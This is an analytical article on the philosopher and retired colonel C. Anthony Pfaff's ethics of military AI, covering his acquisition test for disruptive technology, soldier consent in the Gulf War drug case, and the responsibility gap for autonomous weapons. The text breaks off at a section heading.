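# C. Anthony Pfaff on the ethics of military AI and human-machine teaming

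## Pfaff's career and the ideas he starts from

C. Anthony (Tony) Pfaff is a retired US Army colonel and a philosopher who specializes in the ethics of war. He works at the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, the Army's school for senior officers. Since 2019 he has written several times about artificial intelligence in the armed forces, asking whether a state may acquire it, who is responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does, and when a commander has good reason to act on a machine's advice. He defends military AI with conditions, arguing that autonomous weapons are not evil in themselves and that a state whose rivals are building them may owe it to its citizens and soldiers to build them too, so long as people remain responsible for what the weapons do.

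Pfaff trained in philosophy and served in the Army over roughly the same period. According to the Strategic Studies Institute's biography, *Dr. C. Anthony Pfaff*, he earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and economics at Washington and Lee University, a master's in philosophy at Stanford, where he concentrated on the history and philosophy of science, and a doctorate in philosophy at Georgetown. As a junior officer, he deployed to the Gulf War of 1990–91 with the 82nd Airborne Division. He later taught philosophy at West Point, the Army's officer academy.

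He then became a Foreign Area Officer, the Army's name for a regional specialist, for the Middle East and North Africa. He was defence attaché in Kuwait and Baghdad, and served twice in Operation Iraqi Freedom, once as deputy intelligence chief of a special operations task force and once as senior military adviser to the team that trained Iraq's civilian police. From 2013 to 2016 he advised the State Department on cyber policy and the Middle East, then became director for Iraq on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president. His intelligence work is relevant to his latest writing on AI, which is largely about estimates of enemy intentions that nobody can check before acting on them.

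Pfaff joined the War College in 2016 as research professor for strategy, the military profession and ethics. Patton (2021), in *Dr. Anthony Pfaff examined new territory in ethics*, a college news story, describes his elective on ethics and warfare, which he teaches to officers who will go on to advise senior policymakers. By June 2025 he was director of the college's Strategic Studies Institute and of its press, as the conference booklet of SMA (2025), a Pentagon analysis programme, records. The college reorganised the institute in July 2026. In August 2026 Pfaff was director of its Strategic Research and Assessment Department, and the author's note to Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, calls the research professorship a former post. (The biography in Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph of the same month, still has him holding both.)

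*Fighting with Data* carries the usual notice that its views are the author's and not necessarily those of the Army or the US government. The college gives its authors academic freedom as long as they do not disclose secrets, endanger operations or misrepresent official policy. Pfaff's recommendations to the Pentagon are therefore advice, not American policy. He also heads the press that published the monograph, though the press lists it as peer-reviewed.

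### What he has written

Pfaff first wrote about the military profession. In *Army Professionalism, the Military Ethic, and Officership in the 21st Century*, Nagl, Pfaff and Snider (1999) responded to what they saw as a decline in professionalism among Army officers. They divided that professionalism into ethical, technical and political parts and proposed principles to restore it. In a conference version of the study, Snider, Nagl and Pfaff started from "force protection", the priority commanders give to keeping their own troops safe. Pfaff has kept returning to the question of how much danger a soldier should accept, and on whose behalf.

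Pfaff then published monographs on peacekeeping and the just war tradition in 2000, the Iraqi police in 2008, and ethics in long irregular wars in 2011, all in the Strategic Studies Institute's *Recent Publications*. In 2018 he wrote about soldier enhancement, the use of drugs, implants and other bodily interventions to raise a soldier's abilities above the normal human level. The Atlantic Council's profile, *C. Anthony Pfaff*, also lists articles on espionage, on detention and interrogation, and on the ethics of proxy war, in which a state fights through somebody else's forces. Proxies and autonomous weapons both let a state use force while its own soldiers stay out of the fighting.

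The works on AI are few enough to list:

- March 2019: an essay in the online journal The Strategy Bridge, *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*.
- January 2020: Pfaff (2020), *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, on autonomous weapons and responsibility, in *PRISM*, a journal of the National Defense University.
- January 2020: Pfaff (2020), *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, on when a state may take up such technologies at all, in the *Texas National Security Review*.
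- February 2023: Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023), *Trusting AI*, a study of what the Army has to know in order to use AI well, with Pfaff as project director.
- August 2023: Pfaff and Henschke (2023), *The Ethics of Trusting AI*, a podcast on the same subject.
- August 2026: *Fighting with Data*, on AI in command systems, and the commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, which condenses it.

The two articles published in January 2020 have almost the same title, and the War College has mixed them up. It gave Pfaff its Madigan Award for excellence in scholarship for the academic year 2021. Patton names the *PRISM* article as the winner, but the accompanying link opens the Texas one.

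A dispute at Google prompted the first of these pieces. In 2018 the company withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for intelligence and targeting, after employees objected. Pfaff opened both the 2019 essay and the *PRISM* article with that decision. He took the objectors seriously, partly because the Pentagon needed people with their skills and he thought it would keep losing them until it dealt with their moral concerns openly.

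### The rules of war

Pfaff takes his standards for war from the just war tradition, a body of moral thought that aims to prevent war and, where that fails, to limit the harm. The tradition has stricter and looser versions. In the Texas article, Pfaff mostly follows the political theorist Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* is the standard modern statement of the tradition. He chooses fairly strict standards so that a state can have some confidence in any technology that meets them.

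The tradition has one set of rules for going to war, *jus ad bellum*, and another for how it is fought, *jus in bello*. Under the first, a legitimate authority must make the decision and must have a just cause, which for Pfaff means a response to aggression. The war must also be proportionate, have a reasonable chance of success and be a last resort. Under the second, soldiers must discriminate, directing force so as to avoid harming noncombatants, and the harm they do must be in proportion to the value of the military objective. An attack that will probably kill a watchman's family next door might be justified if the target is a large ammunition depot, but not if it is a single parked truck.

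These rules on fighting apply to both sides, whichever has the better cause. A soldier may kill an enemy because the enemy is a threat, but may no longer do so once the enemy surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

A new weapon is therefore suspect if it makes war more likely, less discriminate or less proportionate. A weapon can do well under one set of rules and badly under the other. For example, a precise remote weapon may spare both civilians and soldiers, and for that reason tempt a government to use force when it could have negotiated.

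Pfaff thinks that a state at war cannot be trusted to weigh the lives saved against the lives lost. A side that believes in its cause will treat victory as the greatest good and discount the enemy lives that stand in the way, including those of civilians. That reasoning could justify using weapons of mass destruction. So he follows Walzer in holding that people keep their rights in war. Those who threaten nobody, on either side, have a right not to be killed intentionally, even if killing them would save more lives than it took.

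Walzer calls the larger body of norms the "war convention". It covers everything that, in his words, helps to "shape our judgments of military conduct": laws, customs, professional codes, religious and philosophical principles, and reciprocal arrangements between enemies. Walzer applies the term to how armies fight. Pfaff uses it a little more broadly, to cover the whole just war tradition, including the rules on going to war.

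The convention changes over time, and Pfaff does not regard every change as a loss. Long-range weapons ended the norms of chivalry, which in his view were more about the honour of knights than about preventing suffering. Whether it is wrong for a technology to upset an old norm therefore depends on what the norm protected.

### Respect for persons

The war convention deals mainly with what one owes an enemy. It offers little guidance on what an army owes its own soldiers or the society they come from. This gap matters a good deal for new technology, because soldiers may have to take an untested drug or work beside a machine they do not understand. Pfaff turns to Immanuel Kant to fill it.

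Kant's argument, as Pfaff uses it, begins with moral autonomy, the capacity to make moral choices. Without that capacity there would be no morality, and nobody could be answerable for anything. Anyone who has it has a dignity that others must respect by treating the person as an end and never merely as a means. Pfaff draws on the American philosopher John Rawls to derive a requirement of fairness from this, which is that people who are equally free are entitled to equal treatment. He also derives a duty to care about how well people live, not only whether they survive.

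Pfaff uses consent to explain how respect of this kind can be compatible with killing. He says people consent through their actions, whatever they want. The thief would prefer to stay out of prison and the soldier would prefer not to charge the hill, but by stealing or enlisting, each has in that sense accepted the consequences. This argument fits volunteers rather well but fits conscripts much less well, since conscripts took on the role under threat of punishment, and many of the enemies a soldier may kill are conscripts.

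Respect also depends on the state of mind of the person who acts. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, Pfaff explains in The Strategy Bridge essay that whoever harms another person must do it intentionally, knowing that they are harming a person, and for reasons that take account of the respect due to that particular person. The two need not meet or speak, and the person harmed may never know that anyone considered the matter, as long as somebody could have found a reason to hold back. Pfaff mentions mercy and compassion, which sometimes lead a soldier to spare an enemy the rules allow him to kill.

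He combines this with an idea from the political philosopher Arthur Isak Applbaum. If a principle sometimes works to a person's advantage and never to their disadvantage, compared with the available alternatives, then whoever follows it can claim to be acting for that person's sake, even without asking for consent. Applbaum's test concerns how people fare under a policy, while Sparrow's concerns the reasons of whoever carries it out. A machine with no reasons of its own fails Sparrow's test however few people it kills, but it might easily pass Applbaum's. Much of Pfaff's case for autonomous weapons depends on letting a pass on Applbaum's test make up for a failure on Sparrow's.

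### What makes soldiering a profession

Pfaff also starts from the claim that the armed forces are a profession in the same sense as medicine. Doctors have expert knowledge that their patients cannot easily check, and they have a jurisdiction, a field of work that law and custom reserve for people with that knowledge. The public lets doctors run much of their own affairs because it trusts them to use what they know for the good of their patients. The military's expertise is in using force on society's behalf, and society gives it some autonomy because it trusts the military to use that expertise for society's good.

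AI strains this arrangement because most of the expertise lies outside the military. Pfaff and colleagues contrast it with the atomic bomb, where the knowledge was held within the defence establishment and a few specialists could look after it. This slightly overstates the difference, since university physicists designed the bomb, but they worked under Army direction and today's AI companies do not. The Army also cannot leave AI to a few experts, because almost everyone in uniform will need some understanding of it. Pfaff and colleagues warn that if officers do not acquire that knowledge, they will cede jurisdiction to outsiders and may lose the public's trust.

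In the Texas article, Pfaff argues that this could end in a bureaucracy that manages civilians' skills while relatively few soldiers carry the risk. He doubts that such a body could handle disruptive technology ethically. This is a forecast, and he gives no example of an army that has gone that way. Armies have long relied on contractors and civilian scientists and have kept their standing. Still, the worry explains why he treats technical ignorance in an officer as almost a moral failing. The profession is supposed to uphold the war convention, and it cannot do so for weapons that only the supplier understands.

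Pfaff considers danger a large part of what makes someone a soldier, although it is not one of the marks of a profession. Society honours soldiers because they accept risk and hardship on its behalf, and he thinks someone who faces neither is closer to a technician than to a warrior. He says armies should be ready for this, but does not say it would be bad.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

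Pfaff's writing on AI covers two kinds of system. A lethal autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. A decision-support system is software that helps people make complex decisions, such as how to plan an operation, move supplies or choose targets.

A system can have AI without being autonomous, and vice versa. Pfaff classifies machines on two scales borrowed from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, a book on building ethical behaviour into robots. One scale measures autonomy and the other measures "ethical sensitivity", or how far a design takes moral considerations into account. A hammer has neither. A rifle has no autonomy, but its safety catch gives it a little ethical sensitivity. A mechanical autopilot that limits how steeply an aircraft banks, to keep passengers comfortable, has more of both.

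In the *PRISM* article, Pfaff groups weapons that fire with programs that only make recommendations, because either may play a part in decisions about life and death, and in both cases the machine takes over some of the deciding. How far the machine can replace human judgment matters more to him than whether it runs on written rules or a neural network. Even a program with no weapon attached can get people killed. In Iraq, one such system recommended a convoy route on which American soldiers then died in an attack.

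His scope was narrower at first. The full title of the 2019 essay mentions both kinds of system, but a note in The Strategy Bridge text limits the term "AI systems" to those that select and engage targets on their own. The *PRISM* article widened the term to include decision support. By 2026 his emphasis had shifted further, and *Fighting with Data* is mostly about software that helps commanders and their staffs plan and choose targets.

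Pairing programs that advise officers with fully autonomous weapons suits some of Pfaff's questions better than others. An officer who orders a strike on a program's advice has still made the decision, and Pfaff accepts that this can preserve the respect that Kant demands. Whether a fully autonomous weapon can preserve it is disputed. The pairing better suits the question of trust, because an officer who cannot tell why the program picked one house and not the one beside it is in much the same position as one who must decide whether to switch on an autonomous weapon.

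## A moral test for acquiring disruptive military technology

In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, Pfaff proposes a single test for whether a government should acquire technologies for AI, soldier enhancement and cyber operations. A government has to make this decision before an officer can decide whether to switch on an autonomous weapon. Many people had written about how armies should use such technologies, but, as Pfaff told the Army War College, far fewer had asked whether armies should acquire them at all.

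Pfaff starts from a conflict of duties. A state must protect its citizens, so it may fail them if it ignores a technology its enemies are adopting. But if it lets necessity override its other commitments, it weakens the rules that make war less likely, which also endangers its citizens.

### What makes a technology disruptive

Pfaff takes the idea of disruption from Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who studied the market for computer hard drives. Smaller drives held less, ran more slowly and cost more per megabyte than the established ones. But they were light and rugged and used little power, which made small, cheap computers possible and opened a much larger market. Companies that did not make them eventually went out of business.

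Pfaff calls a technology disruptive when it changes how rivals compete. It need not be advanced, or even better than what it replaces. He does not count stealth as disruptive, at least in its present form, because all aircraft are hard to detect to some degree and stealth only improves on that. Better engines, radios and explosives improved the battleship without changing how it fought, but they transformed war at sea when navies applied them to aircraft.

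Christensen also thought the theory could predict which companies would succeed, but those predictions have fared badly, and a fund he managed on its principles closed within a year. Pfaff uses the theory to describe disruption without relying on its predictions. That makes his test difficult to apply, because a government has to use it before the disruption happens. Military Strategy Magazine quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who thought enthusiasts had spent a century announcing weapons that would overturn strategy and had perhaps been right only about nuclear weapons.

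Pfaff gives three recent cases in which fairly simple technology surprised its targets: the drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants in September 2019, the amphetamine that Islamic State gave its fighters, and a 2015 power cut that affected 40 million people in Turkey. He states as fact that Iranian hackers caused the power cut, and he uses it twice more later in the argument. His source is an opinion column by Micah Halpern in the New York *Observer*. Halpern made the same claim in a blog post the same month, *Iran Cyber Attack Against Turkey* (2015). The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported the column's claim as an allegation in *Iran allegedly behind nationwide power outage* (2015).

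*Report on Blackout in Turkey on 31st March 2015* (2015), issued jointly by Turkey's grid operator and ENTSO-E, the association of European operators, attributes the blackout to a transmission overload. Hydroelectric plants in the east were running at full load and sending power west along a corridor where four major lines were out of service, three for construction and one for maintenance. One of the remaining lines overloaded and tripped, the parallel lines followed within two seconds, and the whole country was dark twelve seconds after the first fault. The investigators do not list a cyberattack among the main causes. They relied on data from the operators and audited nothing themselves, but the overload explains the blackout without a cyberattack, so Pfaff's example is usable only as a hypothetical.

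The submarine is a better case. Early submarines were slow and thinly armoured and stood little chance against large warships, so navies used them to attack unarmed merchant ships, which international law forbade. Britain had foreseen the threat to its fleet. Under Sir John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, it lost none of its dreadnoughts, the big modern battleships, to German submarines in the First World War. But the submarines sank so many merchant ships that Jellicoe lost his post.

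After the war Britain tried to ban submarine warfare and failed. Britain and the United States then backed a narrower rule, signed in 1936, that required naval vessels to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew and passengers before sinking it. A later change removed this protection from merchant ships that sailed in convoy, defended themselves or carried troops. Germany and the United States ignored the rule in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz partly for breaking it but did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had admitted to doing much the same in the Pacific.

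Pfaff reads this as a norm and a weapon adjusting to each other. States first tried to hold submarines to the old rule, then loosened it and accepted that they would have to defend their merchant ships. Eventually submarines became good enough to fight warships, which the rule had never forbidden. The general ban on attacking the defenceless survived. Pfaff's reading seems fair as long-run history, but it offers little reassurance to an official deciding what to buy, because the protection of merchant crews broke down in both world wars.

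### Four kinds of harm

Pfaff sorts the harms of disruption under moral autonomy, justice, well-being and social disruption. One threat to autonomy is the responsibility gap, in which a machine does wrong and no human is at fault. Enhancing soldiers also threatens autonomy, because a drug that suppresses fear or heightens aggression makes them less answerable for what they do. Their consent may not mean much if refusing the drug lowers their chance of survival. Pfaff regards putting soldiers in that position as a form of coercion.

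Pfaff includes under justice the temptation to use force when a weapon has made doing so less politically risky. In *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) doubt that the rules on going to war can support an objection like this. They argue that nobody can calculate how many extra wars a weapon will cause, because each war affects the next and the weapon may change what war is. They also distinguish the duty to fight only as a last resort from a weapon's influence on politicians who might neglect that duty.

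They are right that a government that attacks too soon has itself broken the rule, whatever weapon it uses. But whoever buys the weapon can still foresee the temptation to attack too soon. That is enough for Pfaff's argument, because he treats lower risk as a danger to manage, not as grounds for a ban.

Justice also covers how an army shares danger among its own people. Pfaff thinks enhanced soldiers may have more reason to complain than those who miss out on enhancement, because they are more lethal and so more likely to see combat.

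Distance does not necessarily protect well-being. Pfaff cites a 2017 study by Alaa Hijazi and colleagues, who found both moral disengagement and intensified guilt among drone operators. Work by A. Phillips and colleagues on British crews in 2019 suggested that hours and shift patterns did at least as much harm as watching the strikes.

Disruptive military technology can affect society by changing what people honour soldiers for. Pfaff worries that soldiers who face no risk become technicians. A small precedent is the dispute over giving drone operators a medal that outranked the Bronze Star, which is normally reserved for service in combat zones. The technology may also affect who serves. Army Cyber Command has discussed altering its physical requirements to attract people with the right skills, and contractors could do some of the work from a desk, which would move the cost of any injuries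 out of the Army's budget. Of the contractors who went to Iraq, 80 per cent reported having health insurance while they were there, but it did not cover symptoms that appeared after they got home.

Military technology also spreads into civilian life, sometimes with harmful results. Addicted troops brought cocaine home from the First World War, and the US Navy's needs pushed nuclear reactors towards designs that were less efficient and riskier than the alternatives.

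### Moral effect and the soldier's consent

The test has three conditions, which Pfaff calls moral effect, necessity and proportionality. Both the technology and the disruption it causes have to meet all three.

A weapon's moral effect is its potential, when used, to conform to moral norms or violate them. Some of these norms are already law, including bans on acquiring weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, are meant to cause unnecessary suffering, or do widespread, lasting and severe damage to the environment. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check new weapons against such rules. Pfaff adds that governments and commanders should avoid deceiving or coercing their own soldiers over new technology, even though those soldiers have agreed to take risks. He writes that soldiers expect the enemy may kill them but do not expect this of their leaders.

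Pay, pensions and medical care compensate soldiers for ordinary dangers, but Pfaff does not think they cover the risks of a technology that nobody has properly studied. To decide when a commander may impose such risks without consent, he uses Applbaum's rule that it is fair to act without people's consent if no one ends up worse off and at least some end up better off. Applbaum illustrates the rule with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which an officer holding 20 prisoners tells a visitor, Jim, that he will kill them all unless Jim kills one. If Jim gives each prisoner an equal chance of being the one killed, all of them can see that he is acting for their sake.

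Pfaff applies the rule to a drug that American troops took in the Gulf War. Nerve agents permanently disable an enzyme that muscles need, and the victim may suffocate. Pyridostigmine bromide, an established treatment for a muscle disease, disables the same enzyme only temporarily, according to *Exposing the latent phenotype of Gulf War Illness*. A dose taken beforehand therefore protects some of the enzyme from the nerve agent.

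The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug for this purpose, so soldiers would normally have had to consent to taking it. *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* describes how that requirement was waived. In October 1990 the Pentagon asked the FDA to create a power to waive consent, and the agency did so in less than two months. The Pentagon applied for a waiver a week later and received it in 18 days. The war began 11 days after that, and soldiers took the tablets under orders. About a quarter of a million people took at least one dose, according to *Effects of Incubation of Human Brain Microvascular Endothelial Cells and Astrocytes*, but nobody knows how much each person took, because the waiver also removed the requirement to keep detailed records.

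The Pentagon said obtaining consent was not feasible. Boyce (2009), in *Waiver of Consent*, Pfaff's main source on the case, took this as a euphemism for not accepting refusal. Boyce also pointed out that researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to chemical agents to find out whether a drug protects them. But the Pentagon could still have tested whether the drug was safe in healthy people. It had been stockpiling the drug since 1986 and, as Pfaff points out, had not collected the data.

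Pfaff still thinks the waiver came close to satisfying Applbaum's rule. The soldiers all faced the same risk of a gas attack, the drug improved everyone's chances, and nobody expected the side effects to kill. Iraq never used gas, so anyone the drug made ill was worse off for having taken it. He replies that the rule depends on what soldiers would have chosen without knowing their own chances.

That changes the rule considerably. All of Jim's prisoners will die if he does nothing, so his choice can't leave any of them worse off, but a drug can leave a soldier worse off if he never meets gas. If "no one is worse off" means only that the gamble looked good for everyone beforehand, the rule permits any drug that officials sincerely believe is a good gamble. This is still stricter than adding up lives, because the gamble has to be good for each soldier and not just for the force as a whole. But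 how good it was depended on side effects that the Pentagon had not studied, so the Pentagon could not know that it was meeting the rule.

Later research makes the bet look worse. More than a third of the nearly 700,000 American veterans of the war have suffered from Gulf War illness, a chronic mixture of fatigue, muscle pain and cognitive problems. *Acetylcholinesterase inhibitor exposures as an initiating factor*, a review, cites many studies that link the illness to pyridostigmine, alone or with other chemicals, and a few in which people who took more tablets were sicker. Without dose records, these correlations cannot establish the cause, and there are other possible causes, including nerve agent itself. Pfaff writes that no soldiers were exposed to nerve agent. That may be true of Iraqi attacks, but *Occupational Exposures and Environmental Health Hazards of Military Personnel* reports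 that the demolition of an Iraqi ammunition store just after the war probably exposed about 100,000 Americans.

The Pentagon also kept the troops uninformed. A spokesman said in 1996 that this had been a "conscious decision", because telling them might have revealed American defences to Iraq (Government Executive, *Gulf War Drug Experiment*, 1996). This counts heavily against the Pentagon by Pfaff's own standard, but he discusses the case in terms of consent and testing and leaves out the secrecy. In *Paternalism, Consent, and the Use of Experimental Drugs in the Military*, Wolfendale and Clarke (2008) consider a different ground for overriding soldiers' wishes, the duty of care that armed forces recognise towards their members. The missing safety data would be a problem for that argument too.

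### Necessity

Walzer describes military necessity as whatever achieves the objective with the least loss of time, lives and money. Pfaff objects that this leaves out what is lost by breaking a norm. Suppose an air force can fly the same number of missions either by giving its pilots amphetamines or by training more crews and moving its bases closer to the targets. The drug is cheaper, but Pfaff would choose the crews and bases as long as the air force can afford them. He calls such an option "sustainable", meaning that it adequately offsets the enemy's advantage, even if it is not the best way to do so. A state has to consider every sustainable option and should prefer one that breaks no norms to a more efficient one that does.

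Pfaff also requires that the technology prevent a disadvantage that an adversary would be likely to exploit, not just bring an advantage. He draws this condition from Albert Einstein, who regretted signing the letter that urged President Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb, but thought the danger of a German bomb had been some justification. As long as Germany had no bomb, the Allies could win by other means, though with greater losses. If Germany had built one first, those means would no longer have worked.

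Walzer allows armies to break the rules of fighting in a "supreme emergency", when defeat is imminent and would be catastrophic. Pfaff cannot use this exception directly, because states usually choose their weapons long before a war. He keeps the idea of a grave threat but drops the requirement that it be imminent.

That makes the condition easier to satisfy than it sounds. When two rivals are arming, each can describe its own programme as insurance against the other's. It is also unclear how expensive an alternative can be before it counts as unsustainable. Pfaff says that NATO could justifiably threaten to use nuclear weapons against a larger Soviet army only if it had no permissible alternative, such as matching that army. He later says that NATO could have matched it with a draft and bigger budgets, but that this would probably have cost too much to be worthwhile.

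### Proportionality

A technology must not do more harm than good. Nobody can say exactly how many civilian lives a military objective is worth, so Pfaff uses proportionality only to rule things out. For instance, a person can know that threatening divorce over the choice of dinner is disproportionate without knowing what the right response would be.

Pfaff requires that the technology's intended effects not be disproportionate. The state must also consider harms that it foresees but does not intend, "independent of how likely they are to occur", and ask whether the technology would still have been worth it if they happened. Finally, it needs controls for harms that nobody foresees. Pfaff does not blame the designers of the atomic bomb if they failed to imagine the far more powerful fusion bomb, but he thinks people can be at fault for not allowing for the limits of their imagination.

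Taken literally, the requirement about foreseen harms would forbid almost everything, because it ignores how likely each harm is. A government can foresee that a planning program might misread a crisis and help start a nuclear war. No gain in efficiency would be worth that, so the rule would forbid the program even though the chance is tiny. But going without the program also carries a remote risk of catastrophe, because a better-equipped enemy might win. The rule would therefore forbid both choices and give the government no way to decide between them.

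Pfaff's argument for ignoring likelihood is also narrower than his conclusion. He relies on the philosopher Patrick Tomlin, who compares two ways of fending off an attacker. One defender tries to kill the attacker but will probably fail. The other tries to inflict a much smaller injury, such as a broken finger, with the same small chance of killing. A calculation of expected harm may treat the two alike, yet trying to kill seems plainly worse, so the defender's intention must matter. That is a good reason to give extra weight to intended harm, but not to ignore the odds of an accident, which nobody intends.

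Thomas Hurka, another philosopher Pfaff cites, weighs harm against expected benefits. He argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that a war with little chance of achieving anything good is disproportionate for that reason. It would be odd to discount a technology's unlikely benefits but not its unlikely harms.

Ignoring likelihood can also make the test too permissive. Pfaff defends the Gulf War drug by comparing the severity of nerve agent poisoning with that of the drug's side effects. Without an estimate of how likely a gas attack was, the same comparison would justify giving the drug to troops in any war.

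Pfaff probably means something milder. In discussing practical measures, he says only that a state should "amplify the weight" it gives to foreseen side effects, and he follows the stricter wording with ways to prevent or reduce the harm. On this reading, the buyer has to investigate and prepare for even a remote catastrophe, but that possibility does not rule out the planning program. This is a sensible duty of care, although a technology would seldom fail the test because of it.

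### Eight measures and two duties

Pfaff turns the three conditions into eight measures for a state that goes ahead:

- Seek soldiers' consent as far as possible, without making refusal very costly for them. Where consent is impossible, make sure that no one is worse off and at least some are better off.
- Plan how to manage proliferation from the start of research.
- Look after soldiers' well-being throughout, and test the effects on operators for every expected use.
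- Share out risk and reward, in general by rotating soldiers between dangerous and safe posts over a career.
- Manage the technology's passage into civilian life, and avoid crowding out designs that would suit civilians better.
- Consider all sustainable alternatives, not only the most efficient.
- Count intended harm whatever its likelihood, and give more weight to foreseen side effects.
- Develop technology that violates norms only to get it banned or to deter others from spreading or using it, and work for the ban at the same time.

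Rotation would be expensive. Soldiers would need several sets of skills and perhaps a wider range of physical and mental abilities. The Army would have to rebuild its career system around these requirements.

The rule on forbidden technology has a precedent in the exploding bullet. Russia acquired one in the 1860s for blowing up ammunition wagons, and its war minister thought it improper to fire at men because it caused needless suffering. In 1868 Russia called a conference in St Petersburg, where the states agreed to ban exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Pfaff concludes that having a weapon can give a state leverage to get rid of it. He distinguishes developing a weapon from fielding it, but says a state should do either only as far as it needs the leverage and has no other way to stop the technology. He admits that control can still fail. Armies in Europe refrained from using chemical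 weapons against each other in the Second World War, but such weapons later killed thousands in the Iran-Iraq War.

Pfaff argues that a state sometimes has a duty to develop a disruptive technology, for example when the disruption leads to better moral outcomes. If AI can make war more humane, and the state can limit the bad effects enough that no one is worse off and some are better off, the state should develop it. This condition is hard to meet if enemy soldiers count, because a weapon that wins wars leaves many of them worse off.

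The other case is where an adversary with the technology could stop the state from meeting its basic obligations to its citizens, for instance by extorting concessions that affect their security, and no alternative carries less moral risk. Weapons of mass destruction are the obvious example. Pfaff doubts that the Russian cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 were serious enough to justify responding with a prohibited technology. A state that builds the technology under this duty must also work to prevent its spread and use.

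### Whether rivals settle the question in advance

Pfaff's test has drawn little published criticism, and nobody seems to have published a full reply. AFCEA's *Ethics and New War Gadgets*, a trade magazine article, quotes him without disagreement. He also discussed the same theme on *Disruptive Technologies*, a podcast from the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center.

Before setting out his three conditions, Pfaff writes that there is "not much more to say" about whether the United States should develop disruptive military technologies, because the pressure to do so will be overwhelming as long as adversaries are willing to. The War College's online journal, War Room, has published a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which is that adversaries are developing AI for combat while the United States and its allies cannot agree on a ban. If this is right, the answer to whether the United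 States should develop military AI in general is yes before anyone applies the test.

Elsewhere Pfaff allows that a state may find a particular technology not worth the moral harm. This is compatible with the premise if the premise applies to the whole field and the conditions apply to each system within it. Even so, the premise largely settles what the necessity condition is supposed to test, because a state has to show that it is avoiding a disadvantage, and the easiest way to do so is to point to a rival's programme.

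Pfaff's own examples suggest that states often misjudge their rivals. Germany never built the bomb that Einstein feared, and Pfaff wonders how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Western Europe. States also don't always build the weapons they can, as the exploding bullet shows. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people.

Yet Pfaff does not say how strong the evidence about a rival must be. This matters most for the duty to build, since an exaggerated report of an enemy's weapon could oblige a state to develop its own, which the enemy could then cite as a reason to start. The necessity condition would be much harder to satisfy if a government first had to show that the rival programme exists, that it would give the rival a usable advantage, and that no agreement was likely to stop it.

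## Autonomous weapons, responsibility and human control

In the *PRISM* article, Pfaff argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be evil in themselves. If they were, they would belong with chemical and biological weapons. A rival's programme could not justify using them, and the only proper American response would be to work for an international ban. He sets pacifists aside, because no argument about one kind of weapon will persuade someone who rejects them all. He then answers the objections that these weapons can cause wrongs for which no human is responsible, and that letting a machine decide whom to kill fails to respect the victim.

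Pfaff grants that autonomous weapons might behave better than soldiers. He cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines can have a better picture of their surroundings and do not act from fear, anger or revenge. But they still make mistakes, and a low rate of mistakes does not determine who should be held responsible for them.

### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary weapon kills the wrong person, the fault usually lies with someone who misused it, built it badly or designed it badly. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, Pfaff gives the example of the American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. Nobody involved meant to hit a hospital. Bad instructions, poor procedures and equipment failures all contributed, possibly along with some recklessness, and the military could trace these and punish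 the people at fault. (He allows that readers may disagree about how severe the punishment was.)

An autonomous weapon may leave investigators with no fault to find. Pfaff explains this by asking how to build a machine that behaves well without supervision. Designers could try to write rules for every situation, but that works only if they know a great deal or give the machine a very limited job. Otherwise they must build a machine that learns, and it would have to infer people's intentions from their behaviour and know which facts about the setting matter. Pfaff borrows an example from Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, in which soldiers hunting an insurgent burst into a room and see several small children running at them with knives. In a Sikh village, the soldiers might know that Sikhs often wear a symbolic dagger, and might see from the way the children run that they are playing.

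Pfaff thought it might be impossible to program this ability into a robot. That part of the argument is dated, since language models can now draw such inferences from a written description. But the gap can arise without it, whenever a machine goes wrong in ways its makers could not have predicted. A neural network stores much of what it has learned in the strength of its connections, which people cannot read the way they read code. After a wrongful death, it may be impossible to tell who made an error, or whether anyone did. Pfaff cites Hin-Yan Liu, who writes on autonomous weapons and the law, as saying that such harm can result from everyone doing a "job well done".

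Liu compares using autonomous weapons to using child soldiers. International law makes it a crime to bring children onto the battlefield, regardless of how they behave there. Liu reads this as a rule meant both to protect children and to exclude fighters who cannot be held responsible for what they do. Machines cannot be held responsible either, so Liu would ban autonomous weapons and prosecute whoever deploys them. But protecting children is a large part of the reason for the law, and machines need no such protection, which weakens the comparison.

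Pfaff agrees that machines cannot be accountable, but asks how much difference this makes, since armies often fail to punish soldiers who plainly are responsible, and that seems to damage the rules just as much. He finds that the difference is in the remedy, because an army can remove whatever kept a guilty soldier from being punished, but it is hard to say what it should do when nobody is guilty.

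Pfaff worries about this because norms disappear when nobody enforces them. If some workers habitually arrive late without consequence, others start arriving late too, and eventually the workplace has no norm of punctuality. If armies write off violations by machines as accidents, commanders will have a reason to use machines more often and to blame them for human faults. This is a prediction, and Pfaff gives no case where it has happened. Excusing a real accident need not weaken a rule. Courts excuse drivers who kill someone through no fault of their own, and dangerous driving is still a crime. Using the machine as an excuse for what people did would weaken the rule far more, but armies can guard against that by keeping records of who decided what.

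### Blaming the commander anyway

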